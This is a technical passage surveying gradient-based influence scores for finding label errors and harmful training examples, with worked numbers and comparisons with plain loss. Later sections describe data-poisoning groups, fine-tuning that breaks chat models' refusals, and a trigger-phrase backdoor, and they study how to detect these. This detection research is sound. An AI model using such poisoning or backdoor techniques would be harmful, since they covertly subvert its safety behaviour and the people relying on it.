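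*F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) defines influence using a statistical test. The test compares many training runs that include an example with many that leave it out, taking one measurement from each run, such as the loss on a test item. The example is influential if someone who sees only a measurement can tell which group it came from. The average difference between the groups is not enough to determine this. Deleting one example might raise accuracy by 0.1 points every time, while deleting another might raise it by 1 point in a tenth of the runs and leave it unchanged in the rest. The average gain is the same, but a team that retrains once will almost always prefer the first deletion.

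Training consists of many similar steps, and Panda and colleagues prove that in this case the problem approaches that of telling apart two bell curves with standard deviation 1 and centres a distance μ apart. We can then rank the examples by μ. At μ = 0, no test does better than guessing, and at μ = 2, the best balanced test is wrong 16% of the time.

Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs. The f-INE method estimates it from the checkpoints of one run and subtracts values from an auxiliary model to remove shared trends. At each checkpoint, it averages the inner products between the test item's gradient and the gradients of a random batch that includes the example, then does the same for a batch without it. It then computes μ at every threshold for separating the two sets of values and keeps the one with the largest magnitude. Picking the largest of many noisy estimates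 tends to overstate the influence.

Panda and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B with three seeds on instructions that included 50 slanted answers about Joe Biden, then ranking the training examples by their influence on test questions about him. The top 20% contained more than 60% of the slanted answers, compared with 44% for LESS, the cross-influence method described earlier. The scores also varied less between seeds, with a 64% lower ratio of standard deviation to mean. But that ratio is a poor guide to the ranking, because adding 10 to every score would shrink it without changing the order.

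f-INE's gain over TracIn was negligible for self-influence. When 20% of the labels in a set of handwritten digits were changed at random, f-INE found 0.05% more of the changed labels than TracIn did, and the two were also about equal on CIFAR-10. These results give little reason to replace TracIn with f-INE in a search for outliers.

### How to run the check

Two runs are enough to show that a ranking is unstable, but getting a precise order takes many more. Karthikeyan and Søgaard found about 82% overlap between two averages of TracIn's cross-influence, each over 20 models, compared with 62% between single models. Kwok and colleagues compared averages over two sets of five runs and found that the median image still moved by 3–10% of the dataset, or 1,500 to 5,000 places out of 50,000, depending on the score. Hard examples, which are at the top of a self-influence ranking, generally varied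 most.

For pretraining, even a second run may cost too much. Sindlinger and colleagues used a single seed for this reason and list it among the limitations of their study. A fine-tuned model is usually small enough to check as follows:

1. Train two models on the same data with the architecture and settings of the final model. Change the seed and the data order.
2. Score the same few thousand randomly chosen texts with both models, using the same layers, loss and checkpoint steps. If the scores rely on random projection, score one model twice to see how much disagreement the projection causes.
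3. Compute the rank correlation, and the overlap for the share of texts that reviewers will actually read. Repeat both within bands of similar length.
4. Stop if the overlap within the bands is close to chance. There is no agreed pass mark above that, but an overlap below one half means that a new seed would replace most of the list. In that case, train more models and compare the average scores from two separate groups of about five runs. If these still share less than half of their top texts, give up on the ranking.
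5. If the overlap is high, start the review with the texts that both models rank near the top, and count how many contain real errors.

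## How many label errors the score finds, and whether plain loss finds as many

Nobody has a complete list of the wrong labels in a large real dataset, so researchers usually test the score on errors they have introduced themselves. They change a known share of the labels, train a model on the corrupted data, rank the examples by self-influence, and count how many of the changed labels appear near the top.

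### Planted errors

Pruthi and colleagues tried to plant plausible errors. They trained a network on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, gave 10% of the images the wrong label that had the highest probability under this network, and trained again on the corrupted data. The first 20% of the TracIn ranking contained more than 80% of the changed labels, compared with 20% for a random ranking and 100% for a perfect one. About four in ten images in that part of the ranking had a changed label.

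At the same point, the two rival methods each recovered less than 50% of the label errors. These were influence functions and the representer point method, which splits a prediction into contributions from training examples. Pruthi and colleagues limited their influence functions to the last layer because the Hessian of the whole network would have taken too much computation. TracIn also used only the last layer here, so this limit probably doesn't explain the gap. A more likely cause is that TracIn added up scores from checkpoints throughout training, while the influence functions used only the final network. That network had 99.6% accuracy on the corrupted training labels, so it had already learned nearly all the wrong ones.

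TracIn again recovered more of the errors on handwritten digits, where the network was small enough for both methods to use all its parameters. Scoring at every training step found the errors only slightly sooner than scoring at checkpoints. The gap between methods can be small on this dataset. The f-INE method of Panda and colleagues did about as well as TracIn, and it found on average only 3.83% more errors than influence functions.

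Results also depend on how many errors there are. Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, varied the share of randomly changed labels from 1% to 30% in image and tabular data, and flagged as many examples as there were errors. Self-influence did worse at the lower error rates, and did much worse when the errors affected only one class.

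Precision drops at low error rates partly because there are fewer wrong labels to find. Suppose a cutoff catches 80% of the wrong labels and 5% of the right ones. If 20% of all labels are wrong, then 80% of the flagged examples are errors. If only 2% are wrong, that share falls to about 25%, although the score separates right from wrong labels just as well. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (Chong, Hong and Manning, 2022) cites estimates that 1–5% of the labels in common benchmarks are wrong, well below the 10–20% that researchers often plant in tests. Precision measured on planted errors is therefore usually higher than it would be on real data.

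### Errors that people make

Bejan and colleagues tested planted and real errors on the same dataset, Natural Questions, using the ABIF influence function. First they shuffled the labels of 10% of the examples. With last-layer scores, 94% of the shuffled labels fell in the top 30% of the ranking, but only 29% fell in the top 20%, where chance would put 20%. About two thirds of the planted errors therefore ranked between the top 20% and the top 30%, below a large group of examples with their original labels. Bejan and colleagues suggest that the dataset already contained other outliers that harm the model more.

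The test on real label errors used 205 randomly chosen examples that experts had checked when the dataset was created. None of the mislabeled examples was in the top 20% of the ranking.

The sample is too small to show that the top fifth is free of errors. About 41 of the 205 examples would be in that fifth, and finding no wrong labels among 41 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 7%. In a training set of 276,000 examples, a 7% error rate in the top fifth would mean almost 4,000 wrong labels. Still, the result gives a reviewer no reason to start with the top fifth.

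The score may have found shuffled answers but missed real mistakes partly because a shuffled answer usually has nothing to do with its question, while human mistakes tend to be plausible. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, examined CIFAR-100N, a set of photographs labelled by annotators. In 35% of the errors, the annotator had chosen a closely related class, such as the wrong kind of tree.

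Annotators can also misread the same kind of question in the same way. Their wrong labels are then consistent, and the model can learn the mistake as a rule. Chong and colleagues compared different kinds of errors in tweets labelled with parts of speech. Randomly changed labels had distinctly high losses under a language model, but the losses of human annotators' wrong labels overlapped much more with those of correct labels.

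Natural Questions also contains many questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer. "No answer" is therefore a common label, and a model may give it a fairly high probability even on examples where that label is wrong.

The number of errors found also depends on what counts as an error. Bejan and colleagues counted debatable labels as correct, and about a third of the annotations in Natural Questions are debatable. An ambiguous example near the top of the ranking therefore counted as a false alarm, although a reviewer might have wanted to see it. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) describes an input that belongs to one class with 99% probability and to another with 1%. Whether the rarer label counts as an error depends on the chosen threshold.

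Self-influence does find human errors in some datasets. Li and colleagues fine-tuned three language models on a version of NoisyAG-News, a set of news articles with human topic labels, in which 37.8% of the labels were wrong. They measured each ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label ranks above a randomly chosen right one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. TracIn reached 0.84 to 0.85 on these errors, compared with 0.59 to 0.84 on three other text tasks with 40% of the labels changed at random. The poor result on Natural Questions may therefore not apply to classification, at least when errors are this common.

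### Plain loss

The squared gradient length depends largely on the prediction error, so plain loss, which needs only a forward pass, might find the same label errors. Zhu and Cangelosi prefer self-influence to loss on theoretical grounds, because self-influence reflects how the model trains. Measurements only partly support this preference.

Li and colleagues compared the self-influence score with plain loss on 22 combinations of image dataset and network, and on nine of text dataset and language model. The labels included human, web and random errors. The table gives the mean AUC.

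| Score | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, final model | 0.838 | 0.564 |
| Self-influence, final model | 0.827 | 0.556 |
| TracIn, summed over saved checkpoints | 0.935 | 0.760 |

Computed on the final model, self-influence was on average no better than loss. Most of these models had learned almost all their wrong labels, so both the loss and the gradient on those labels were small. TracIn did better because it also used earlier checkpoints, when the wrong labels still stood out.

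But loss benefits from an early checkpoint too. In eight image comparisons, the loss after the second epoch, which takes a single forward pass to compute, had a mean AUC of 0.973. TracIn, which summed squared gradients over five checkpoints from the whole run, had a mean of 0.940. Loss had the higher AUC in seven of the eight comparisons and was 0.001 lower in the other.

The right moment can be hard to find. These networks had been pretrained on a large image collection, so they learned simple classes quickly. But on a dataset of 101 kinds of food with 40% of its labels changed, their predictions still matched fewer than half of the training labels after two epochs, though 60% of the labels were correct. At that point, a difficult photograph with a correct label can have as high a loss as a mislabeled one.

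Starting from too late a checkpoint can also make TracIn miss label errors. In *Data Valuation Without Training of a Model* (2023), TracIn used checkpoints from the 20th epoch onwards. It found fewer planted errors in Fashion-MNIST, a set of simple clothing pictures, than a score that requires no training, but more in the harder CIFAR-100. The paper attributes the Fashion-MNIST result to the network having already memorised some of the wrong labels by the 20th epoch.

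Averaging the loss over several checkpoints would avoid having to choose one and would still need only forward passes. Li and colleagues did not test this, although comparing the average with self-influence would show more directly whether the gradients help find label errors.

They did test loss on held-out data, by splitting the training set into four parts and predicting each part with a model trained on the other three. They ranked examples by the probability of the recorded label, which gives the same order as held-out loss. Across 11 image settings with one network, held-out loss had a mean AUC of 0.969, compared with 0.934 for TracIn, and was ahead in all 11. In a separate test on CIFAR-100, where 40% of the labels were changed to a fixed similar class, TracIn was slightly ahead, with 0.709 against 0.691.

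Once a model has memorised its training set, its loss on each training example is close to zero, so an example's held-out loss almost equals its leave-one-out effect. Training on three of four parts of the data approximates this effect, although it leaves out a quarter of the data at once. This takes four extra training runs, which is practical for fine-tuning but rarely for pretraining.

Held-out loss can find real label errors in text as well. Chong and colleagues fine-tuned the language model DeBERTa-v3 to classify the sentiment of reviews, ranked test reviews by loss, and showed the highest-ranked ones to crowd workers. By the workers' judgements, 68% of the film reviews they saw and 64% of the Amazon reviews had wrong or disputed labels. Chong and colleagues did not test self-influence.

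### A large gain on a language model

The largest reported advantage over loss comes from *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (2025). The researchers replaced 20% of the answers in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with other numbers, then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the altered data with LoRA. The table gives the percentage of all changed answers that appear in the top part of each ranking. The paper calls this precision, but its formula is for recall.

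| Score | Top 20% | Top 30% | Top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 20.0 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| Loss | 28.4 | 39.3 | 57.4 |
| Influence functions | 67.2 | 71.4 | 88.5 |
| TracIn | 78.4 | 84.5 | 99.2 |

The main text does not state which checkpoint the losses come from. If they come from the finished model, the test compares loss at one checkpoint with gradients at several. That difference would not explain why influence functions, which also use a single model, did so much better than loss. In Li and colleagues' nine text settings, however, self-influence on the final model improved on loss by at most 0.014 in AUC, although their version left out the Hessian.

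The loss baseline also did surprisingly badly on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, in the same paper. The 20% of examples with the highest loss contained 19.5% of the changed labels, slightly below the 20% expected from a random order. A network would normally have a high loss on a randomly chosen label unless it had memorised that label. The GSM8K result therefore needs repeating with losses from several known checkpoints.

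Both papers support using TracIn rather than the loss of a fully trained language model. Their text experiments don't test whether TracIn also beats loss from an early checkpoint or loss averaged over the checkpoints TracIn uses. For now, a team has no strong reason to compute gradients before trying these two scores, which need less computation.

### Error norms, margins, forgetting and classes

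EL2N is the square root of the error factor in the last-layer formula, so it leaves out the size of the features. With two labels, it ranks examples at a single checkpoint exactly as loss does. With more labels, the two rankings can differ, as in the example of Lyon and Marek. Li and colleagues did not include EL2N, but it is easy to add to a test because it needs only a forward pass.

Margin and forgetting measures also use the model's predictions instead of its gradients. *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets* (2023) describes one of each. The area under the margin is the logit of the recorded label minus the highest other logit, averaged over several epochs. A low value suggests a label error. The measure can catch an error that the model later memorises, because the average includes early epochs. Second-split forgetting time requires more training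 on a separate part of the data. It records when the model permanently stops predicting an example's recorded label, which tends to happen early for wrong labels.

Li and colleagues tested a different margin, which compares an example's features with the average features of each class. Its mean AUC was 0.888 on the final image models, higher than that of either loss or self-influence, but only 0.578 on text.

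Their own method reached a mean AUC of 0.949 on images and 0.723 on text without using earlier checkpoints. It ignores the gradient's size and looks at how the absolute values of its entries are spread over the parameters. It compares this pattern with the average for each class, and flags an example if the pattern fits better after switching to the closest other label. TracIn had a higher mean AUC on text, but the difference was not statistically significant.

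Class-based influence functions use cross-influence. In *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2023) observed that a mislabelled example reliably harms predictions for its true class, while its effect on other classes is mostly noise. For each class, their method averages an example's influence on the reference examples in that class, then keeps the most harmful average. The original version averages over all classes together.

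Separating by class helps most when the reference examples contain errors. In a test on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, the reference examples were a random, uncleaned part of the training data. Errors made up 64% of the class-based version's top 20%, compared with 34% for the original version. But when Myrtakis and colleagues compared a class-based score with self-influence on images and tables, self-influence found more of the randomly changed labels. It also needed no reference examples, whereas the class-based score used validation data that the researchers assumed was clean.

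### Measuring precision and recall on one's own data

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 examples, and 2,000 of them have wrong labels. Reviewers inspect the 1,000 examples with the highest self-influence and find 300 errors. Precision, the share of inspected examples that are errors, is 300/1,000 = 30%. Recall, the share of all errors that the reviewers found, is 300/2,000 = 15%. Since 2% of all labels are wrong, 1,000 examples chosen at random would contain about 20 errors, so inspecting by self-influence finds 15 times as many. Even a perfect ranking could not give a recall above 50% here, because 1,000 inspections can find at most 1,000 of the 2,000 errors.

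The reviewers can calculate precision from the examples they have inspected, but for recall they also need the total number of errors. Chong and colleagues point out that finding this number exactly would mean checking the whole dataset again. The reviewers can estimate it by checking 1,000 examples drawn at random from the 99,000 they have not inspected. If 17 are wrong, they can expect about 1,683 errors in the uninspected part and 1,983 in total, which gives a recall of about 15%.

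| Random audit | Errors found | Estimated recall | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 examples | 5 | 15% | 7% to 36% |
| 1,000 examples | 17 | 15% | 10% to 23% |

The audit also shows which kinds of error the score misses, something precision alone can't show. For example, the 300 errors at the top of the ranking might all be garbled answers, while most of the errors ranked lower come from annotators misunderstanding one instruction.

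The way reviewers work can change the result as much as the choice of score. Chong and colleagues took 1,310 film reviews that an earlier project had flagged as likely label errors and asked crowd workers to judge them again, with extra checks against careless or dishonest work. As before, a label counted as wrong unless at least three of five workers confirmed it. The number of errors fell from 725 to 541, which lowered precision from 55% to 41% for the same list. The same reviewers should therefore judge both the ranked and the random examples, in mixed order and without seeing the scores.

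Planted errors are still useful for a quick comparison before anyone reads the examples. They should be about as common as real errors and as similar to them as possible. Chong and colleagues plant errors by replacing some final labels with those of annotators who disagreed, which is possible if the dataset has kept each annotator's labels.

The same review can compare self-influence with loss. Suppose the two top-1,000 lists share 700 examples. The reviewers then read 1,300 examples, and any difference in the number of errors found comes from the 300 unique to each list. If 90 of the 300 unique to self-influence are errors and 75 of the 300 unique to loss are, self-influence finds 15 more errors. The 95% margin of error on that difference is about 21, so the difference could be due to chance, and loss is the better choice because it takes less computing.

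## Harmful examples that get low scores

The top of a self-influence ranking contains the examples that the model predicted badly at the saved checkpoints. A harmful example that the model predicts well ends up near the bottom, where a reviewer who starts at the top will probably never see it.

### The low-loss penalty

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, call this effect the low-loss penalty. It follows from the chain rule, which makes an example's gradient the product of how fast the loss changes with the model's output and how fast the output changes with the parameters. They prove that in a model with a single output, trained with logistic or squared loss, a lower loss always means a smaller first factor. With many labels, this is usually true but has exceptions.

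Suppose a two-label classifier assigns a probability of 0.999 to one example's wrong label and 0.95 to another example's right label. If the examples' features are equally large, their error factors are 0.000002 and 0.005, so the correctly labeled example scores 2,500 times as high. Earlier in training, the mislabeled example may have changed the model a great deal as its label's probability rose from 0.02 to 0.999. The score includes this change only if an engineer saved a checkpoint before the rise ended.

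The formula is still correct at the late checkpoint, because one more training step on the wrong label would change very little. But a low score at that point doesn't mean the example is harmless.

### Outliers the model has already fitted

A point with high leverage pulls a regression towards itself, which shrinks its residual to (1 − leverage) times what it would be if the regression were fitted without the point. At a leverage of 0.99, a residual of 10 becomes 0.1.

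The influence function gives this outlier a score of 0.0099. An ordinary point with a residual of 1 and a leverage of 0.01 scores slightly higher, at 0.01. Yet deleting the outlier raises its loss by 50, compared with only 0.01 for the ordinary point.

A neural network that trains for long enough also fits its wrong labels, as Pruthi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network did, and the gradients for those examples become small. Their network for handwritten digits, also trained with 10% wrong labels, matched only 89.94% of the labels, about what it would get by learning all the right ones and none of the wrong ones. The mislabeled digits should therefore have large gradients even at a late checkpoint.

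Earlier checkpoints are useful because of the order in which networks learn. *LoD* (2025) recounts that networks fit correctly labelled examples first and memorise wrong labels only after enough passes through the data, whatever the optimiser or architecture.

### Copies that support one another

A duplicated example can drop from the top of the ranking even without high leverage. Suppose a one-parameter regression includes a bad record with a feature value of 1. The squared feature values of all the other data add up to 1, and a model fitted to those data alone misses the bad record's label by 10. With k copies of the record, each copy has a residual of 10/(1 + k) and a leverage of 1/(1 + k).

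| Copies | Residual | Score of each copy | Rise in loss on the record if one copy goes | Rise if all copies go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 48 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 49.5 |

Nine copies together pull the model further from the rest of the data than one copy does, but each scores 125 times lower than a single copy would on its own. The score is a fair estimate of the effect of removing one copy, but nobody would want to remove just one. Leaving out the Hessian doesn't help much, since the squared gradient length still falls from 25 to 1.

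Near-copies have a similar effect in language models. In the retraining experiment by Meeus and colleagues described earlier, about 15 out of 16 models were trained on at least one of a record's four near-duplicates, so leaving out the record itself made less difference.

To detect such records, they also divided the largest influence on each record by the second largest. The ratio averaged 9.1 for unique records and 1.3 for records with near-duplicates. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio among images with above-median self-influence belonged to one with a natural near-duplicate. Its self-influence was 0.6680, and the near-duplicate's influence on it was 0.6681. This image still scored above the median, so a copy doesn't always put an example at the bottom of the ranking. Computing the ratio requires cross-influence, which they estimated from 1,000 trained models, so ordinary duplicate-detection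 software is a much more practical way to find copies.

### Errors that follow a rule

Mislabelled examples can get low scores even when their texts are all different, if most similar examples have the same wrong label. Suppose annotators have marked 90% of the sarcastic complaints in a set of reviews as positive. A model that learns this pattern without memorising individual reviews gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 on any sarcastic complaint. The error factor is 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 for the wrong labels and 2 × 0.9² = 1.62 for the right ones. The few correctly labelled complaints therefore score 81 times as high as the mislabelled ones, and someone who trusted the ranking would change correct labels to wrong ones.

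If only 20% of the sarcastic complaints had wrong labels, the same calculation would give 1.28 for the wrong labels and 0.08 for the right ones. The score measures disagreement with similar examples, so high scores indicate errors only when errors are the minority among those examples. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* states in a footnote that the method assumes a few wrong labels among many right ones, with no systematic mislabelling.

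Human errors often break this assumption. Chong and colleagues found that pretrained language models were robust to random label noise but not to human errors, which correlate with the input text. That correlation may also explain the missed errors in Natural Questions. Bejan and colleagues found them mostly in the low and middle fifths of the ranking, but did not test whether the errors followed a rule.

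A test set from the same annotators won't reveal a systematic error either, because repeating the mistake counts as correct. Bejan and colleagues suggest this is one reason removing high-scoring examples helped more when the test data came from a different source.

### When the good examples are the unusual ones

In some datasets, most labels are right but correlate with a misleading feature of the inputs. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (Jung, Song and colleagues, 2024) studied a set of face photographs in which most of the young people were women and most of the old people were men. A network trained to recognise age can use gender as a shortcut. Photographs that break this pattern, such as those of boys and very old women, are rare and contradict what the network has learned. They can therefore get high self-influence scores, while the majority that reinforce the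 shortcut get low ones. Deleting the highest-scoring photographs would strengthen the bias.

Jung and colleagues wanted to find these rare examples to train on them more, but ordinary self-influence did this poorly. When they flagged as many examples as there were exceptions, in most cases fewer than 25% of the flagged examples were exceptions. A seagull photographed in a desert breaks the usual link between seagulls and the sea, but it still looks like a seagull, so a trained network can often recognise it. Precision fell further as training continued and the networks learned more of the real features.

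They addressed this by scoring after only five epochs and training with a loss function that emphasises easy examples, which makes the network rely more on the shortcut. They repeated the process with three differently initialised networks and kept only the examples that appeared in all three top lists. This last step alone improved precision by 16.11% on average.

When most of a dataset is noise, the scores can come from a model trained on a different dataset. A model trained on Paracrawl, which is mostly noise, could learn to treat the most common kinds of bad translation as normal. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) instead computed the scores with a model trained on WMT17, a cleaner translation dataset of 6 million sentences. At the paper's reported speed of 2.2 million examples per hour, scoring all 100 million Paracrawl pairs would take about 45 hours.

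Bejan and colleagues also used a model trained on clean data for Paracrawl, but they did not examine how this choice affects the results. A score from such a model partly measures how much a sentence differs from the clean data. A good translation on an unfamiliar subject can therefore score high, and some of these will probably rank near the top.

### Groups that someone inserted on purpose

An attacker who wants a model to fail on particular inputs may add a small group of examples to its training data. The attack works only if the model learns a consistent association from these examples, and a model that has learned it predicts the whole group well. The examples can therefore get low self-influence scores, as duplicates and systematic errors do, and a defender who looks for high scores can miss them.

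Hammoudeh and Lowd built a deliberately easy test of whether influence estimates can find such a group. The clean data were 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of frogs and aeroplanes. They added 150 handwritten zeros from MNIST, a standard set of digits, and labelled them all "airplane". Networks trained without the zeros split new zeros almost evenly between the two classes, while those trained with them classified every new zero as an aeroplane. The 150 images therefore clearly determined the answer.

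They trained 30 networks, picked a random new zero for each, and ranked the training images by their estimated influence on it. None of the four standard estimators, which included TracIn and influence functions, consistently placed the training zeros in the top five. Influence functions ranked frogs as the most influential. The networks had learned the zeros so well that their loss on them was often several orders of magnitude lower than on the photographs, so the zeros' gradients were small too. Estimators that used only the final network did up to ten times worse than those that used checkpoints from the whole run.

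This result differs from the earlier test, in which self-influence found nearly all the zeros hidden among photographs of aeroplanes, because the two models have different tasks. The diffusion model in that test has to predict the noise at every pixel of an image, while the classifier needs only one easily recognised feature to label a zero correctly. An example's score depends on how hard the model's task is on that example, so how strange it looks to a person is a poor guide to its score.

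### Why the cure needs a second example

Hammoudeh and Lowd's fix, renormalised influence, divides each gradient by its length before taking the inner product, so the result depends only on how closely the two gradients' directions match. In the test with the zeros, this improved average precision by a factor of up to 25. Average precision measures how near the top of a ranking the inserted examples are. The five highest-ranked images were now consistently zeros.

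The same step can't fix self-influence, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the test example's gradient has length 1, and the cosine measures how closely a training gradient matches its direction.

| | Clean example | Inserted example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 1 | 0.001 |
| Cosine with the test gradient | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Cross-influence | 0.05 | 0.0009 |
| Renormalised cross-influence | 0.05 | 0.9 |
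| Self-influence | 1 | 0.000001 |
| Renormalised self-influence | 1 | 1 |

Renormalising removes the penalty from both self-influence and cross-influence, but only cross-influence can still rank examples, using the directions of their gradients. Hammoudeh and Lowd also scale each layer's gradient separately, which would give every example a self-influence equal to the number of layers.

A defender usually doesn't know which prediction an attacker wanted to change, so Hammoudeh and Lowd compute renormalised influence for every test example that matters to the defender. They look for predictions on which unusually many training examples have an extreme influence, remove those examples, retrain, and repeat until the suspicious prediction changes.

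The procedure was tested on published attacks against speech, image and text models. In one test, the training data of RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, contained 50 inserted texts among 67,349 clean ones. The procedure removed 99.6% of the inserted texts and only 0.02% of the clean ones. In the hardest image test, it removed 65.1% of the inserted images and again 0.02% of the clean data. The attack then failed on the examined prediction in every test, but this was guaranteed because the procedure stops only when that prediction changes.

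In the speech data, some clean recordings had much longer gradients than any inserted recording, so gradient length alone would not have separated the two. Hammoudeh and Lowd warn that the method may fail if the inserted group is very small, or if it makes up about 10% of the data and no longer stands out.

*Follow the Gradient*, a recent paper, also compared gradients to find harmful data. It examined two language models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code. It compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 closely matched secure code examples with those of the models' own harmful answers to questions unrelated to coding. An insecure example ranked above a secure one 86.5% of the time (chance is 50%) for a Mistral model, but only 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model.

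Having something to compare training examples with doesn't guarantee finding the harmful ones. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) used standard influence functions to look for training data that made the small language model Pythia-160M produce toxic text. Removing up to 10% of the training data and retraining reduced toxicity by at most 10%.

Self-influence can still pick out some data that damages a model's safety. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) uses it to find outliers in harmless-looking fine-tuning data. But searching for high scores can find harmful examples only if they are also outliers for the model.

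### Finding what the ranking hides

For single outliers that the model later memorises, the simplest remedy is to score several early checkpoints and inspect the top of each checkpoint's list separately. Scoring only one checkpoint could easily miss a group like the zeros, whose median loss varied by seven orders of magnitude within the third epoch of that test. However, early lists will also contain more good examples that are merely hard.

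Duplicates should be removed before training, not just before scoring. In the regression example, one copy still scores 0.1 if the model trained on all nine, but retraining with a single copy raises its score to 12.5. Recording how many copies each text had is also useful, since a bad text that occurred nine times may come from a faulty source with other errors.

Held-out loss, described earlier, can reveal a memorised outlier, but a random split rarely works when the outlier has copies in the data. If nine copies are randomly assigned to four parts, the chance that they all land in the same part is 1 in 65,536. Otherwise, the model that predicts each copy has trained on at least one of the others. All copies and near-copies of a text therefore need to go into the same part.

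The same approach can test larger groups, such as all the labels from one annotator or all the pages from one website. The team trains a model without the group and measures the model's average loss on it, then repeats this for random groups of the same size with a similar mix of topics. If the loss is much higher on an annotator's group than on the random groups, that suggests the annotator labels differently from the others, though reviewers still have to decide who is right.

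Removing part of the data doesn't help if all the annotators make the same mistake, because the model learns it from the rest. If trusted data exist, a model trained on them can expose the mistake. Otherwise, someone who knows the subject has to read a random sample of the low-scoring examples alongside the labelling instructions and check whether the instructions are wrong.

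## What tests on large language models show about gradient-based influence

Most tests of gradient-based influence on large language models concern cross-influence. Researchers check whether the training examples ranked highest for an answer could have caused it. Self-influence avoids some of the problems found in these tests, but several of the remedies don't apply to it.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model they had been applied to before was an image model with 300 million. The main obstacle was the inverse Hessian. The usual method, LiSSA, approximates the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient, H⁻¹g, through repeated small corrections. Each correction takes about as much computation as a gradient, and a query often needs thousands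 of them.

Grosse and colleagues used a faster approximation called EK-FAC. It replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which leaves out the network's own curvature and so has no negative curvature. It also treats each layer separately and assumes that, within a layer, the input activations a vary independently of the errors δ. Two small matrices then describe the layer: A, the average of aaᵀ, and S, the average of δδᵀ. These matrices define a set of directions, and EK-FAC uses the average squared gradient along each direction as the curvature there. K-FAC is the same method without this last step.

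With K-FAC and no damping, the self-influence of a single token in one layer is

(δᵀS⁻¹δ)(aᵀA⁻¹a)

This is the earlier product ‖δ‖²‖a‖², prediction error times features, with each factor measured against its usual size in the training data.

Retraining a large language model to check the estimates would have taken far too much computation, so Grosse and colleagues compared them with a more local change, in which one example gains weight while a penalty keeps the model's predictions and parameters near their current values. On small networks and on a language model with 810 million parameters, EK-FAC matched this change about as well as LiSSA, and both matched it better than plain inner products of gradients.

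In tests on large language models, no single text had much influence on the answers studied. Adding a copy of one text rarely raised the log-probability of a whole answer by more than 0.1. This finding does not apply to self-influence, because many texts support a typical answer but few support an outlier.

### Tracing harmful answers to harmful examples

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, concluded that influence functions perform poorly on most tasks. (This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who compared self-influence with loss.) In one test, they used LoRA with a rank of 4 to fine-tune Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, two chat models that normally refuse dangerous requests. The training data consisted of 20, 60 or 230 harmless examples from Alpaca and 20 dangerous requests with answers from TinyLlama, a small model without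 safety training. (These counts come from the results table, and the paper's text gives different ones.)

The harmful examples clearly affected the model's behavior as a group. After training on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples, Llama-2 complied with about 90% of new dangerous requests, compared with 0.48% after training on harmless examples alone.

For each harmful answer, Li and colleagues then ranked the training examples by influence. Accuracy is how often the top-ranked example was harmful, and coverage is the share of the 20 harmful examples that ranked in the top 20. They compared three influence estimates with representation similarity, which uses no gradients and compares the final layer's activations at the last token of each text. The table gives accuracy and coverage for Llama-2, in percent.

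| Method | Half harmful | A quarter harmful | About 8% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 50, 50 | 25, 25 | 8, 8 |
| Gradients without the Hessian | 95.0, 65.4 | 29.2, 32.8 | 0.1, 13.4 |
| LiSSA | 95.0, 65.5 | 40.8, 33.8 | 0.3, 14.3 |
| DataInf | 92.5, 58.8 | 52.5, 24.0 | 7.3, 13.6 |
| Representation similarity | 97.5, 97.9 | 97.5, 49.7 | 97.7, 51.3 |

Representation similarity almost always ranked a harmful example first, but it was much worse at finding all of them. On Mistral, when 8% of the data was harmful, its top 20 contained only about 3 of the 20 harmful examples.

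The gap between methods also depended on the task. When Llama-2 had learned ten ways of transforming a sentence, such as removing all vowels, Hessian-free influence ranked an example of the right transformation first in 14% of cases, while representation similarity did so in 100%. When it had learned ten types of arithmetic problem, the figures were 98% and 100%.

### Long gradients at the top of every list

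The 0.1% in the table is far below the 8% expected by chance, so noise alone can't explain it. Coverage, however, was above chance. The harmful examples therefore had more influence than average, but a few harmless ones outranked them almost every time.

Differences in gradient length would produce this pattern because examples with very long gradients can top the list for many different answers.

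A follow-up by the same team supports this explanation. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), Li, Zhao and colleagues again mixed a few harmful examples into a larger harmless dataset and measured what share of the ten top-ranked examples was harmful. The share was 0.035 for TracIn and 0.904 for LESS on Llama-2-7B, and 0.186 and 0.959 on Llama-3-8B. LESS scales gradients to length one but also adjusts them for the Adam optimiser, so the scaling may not account for the whole gain.

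Scaling was not enough in a second test, where the inserted examples taught the model to answer dangerous requests only when they contained a trigger phrase. LESS scored only 0.121 on Llama-2-7B and 0.056 on Llama-3-8B, while the team's own method scored 1.000 on both. That method compares the activations at the last prompt token together with the gradient with respect to the activations at the first response token.

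If gradient length causes this failure, the harmless examples that interfere with tracing an answer are also the ones with the highest self-influence, and a reviewer looking for outliers wants to see them. But the test gives no reason to expect the 20 harmful examples to rank near the top by self-influence, since they resemble one another and the model learned them well.

### Is the inverse Hessian almost a multiple of the identity?

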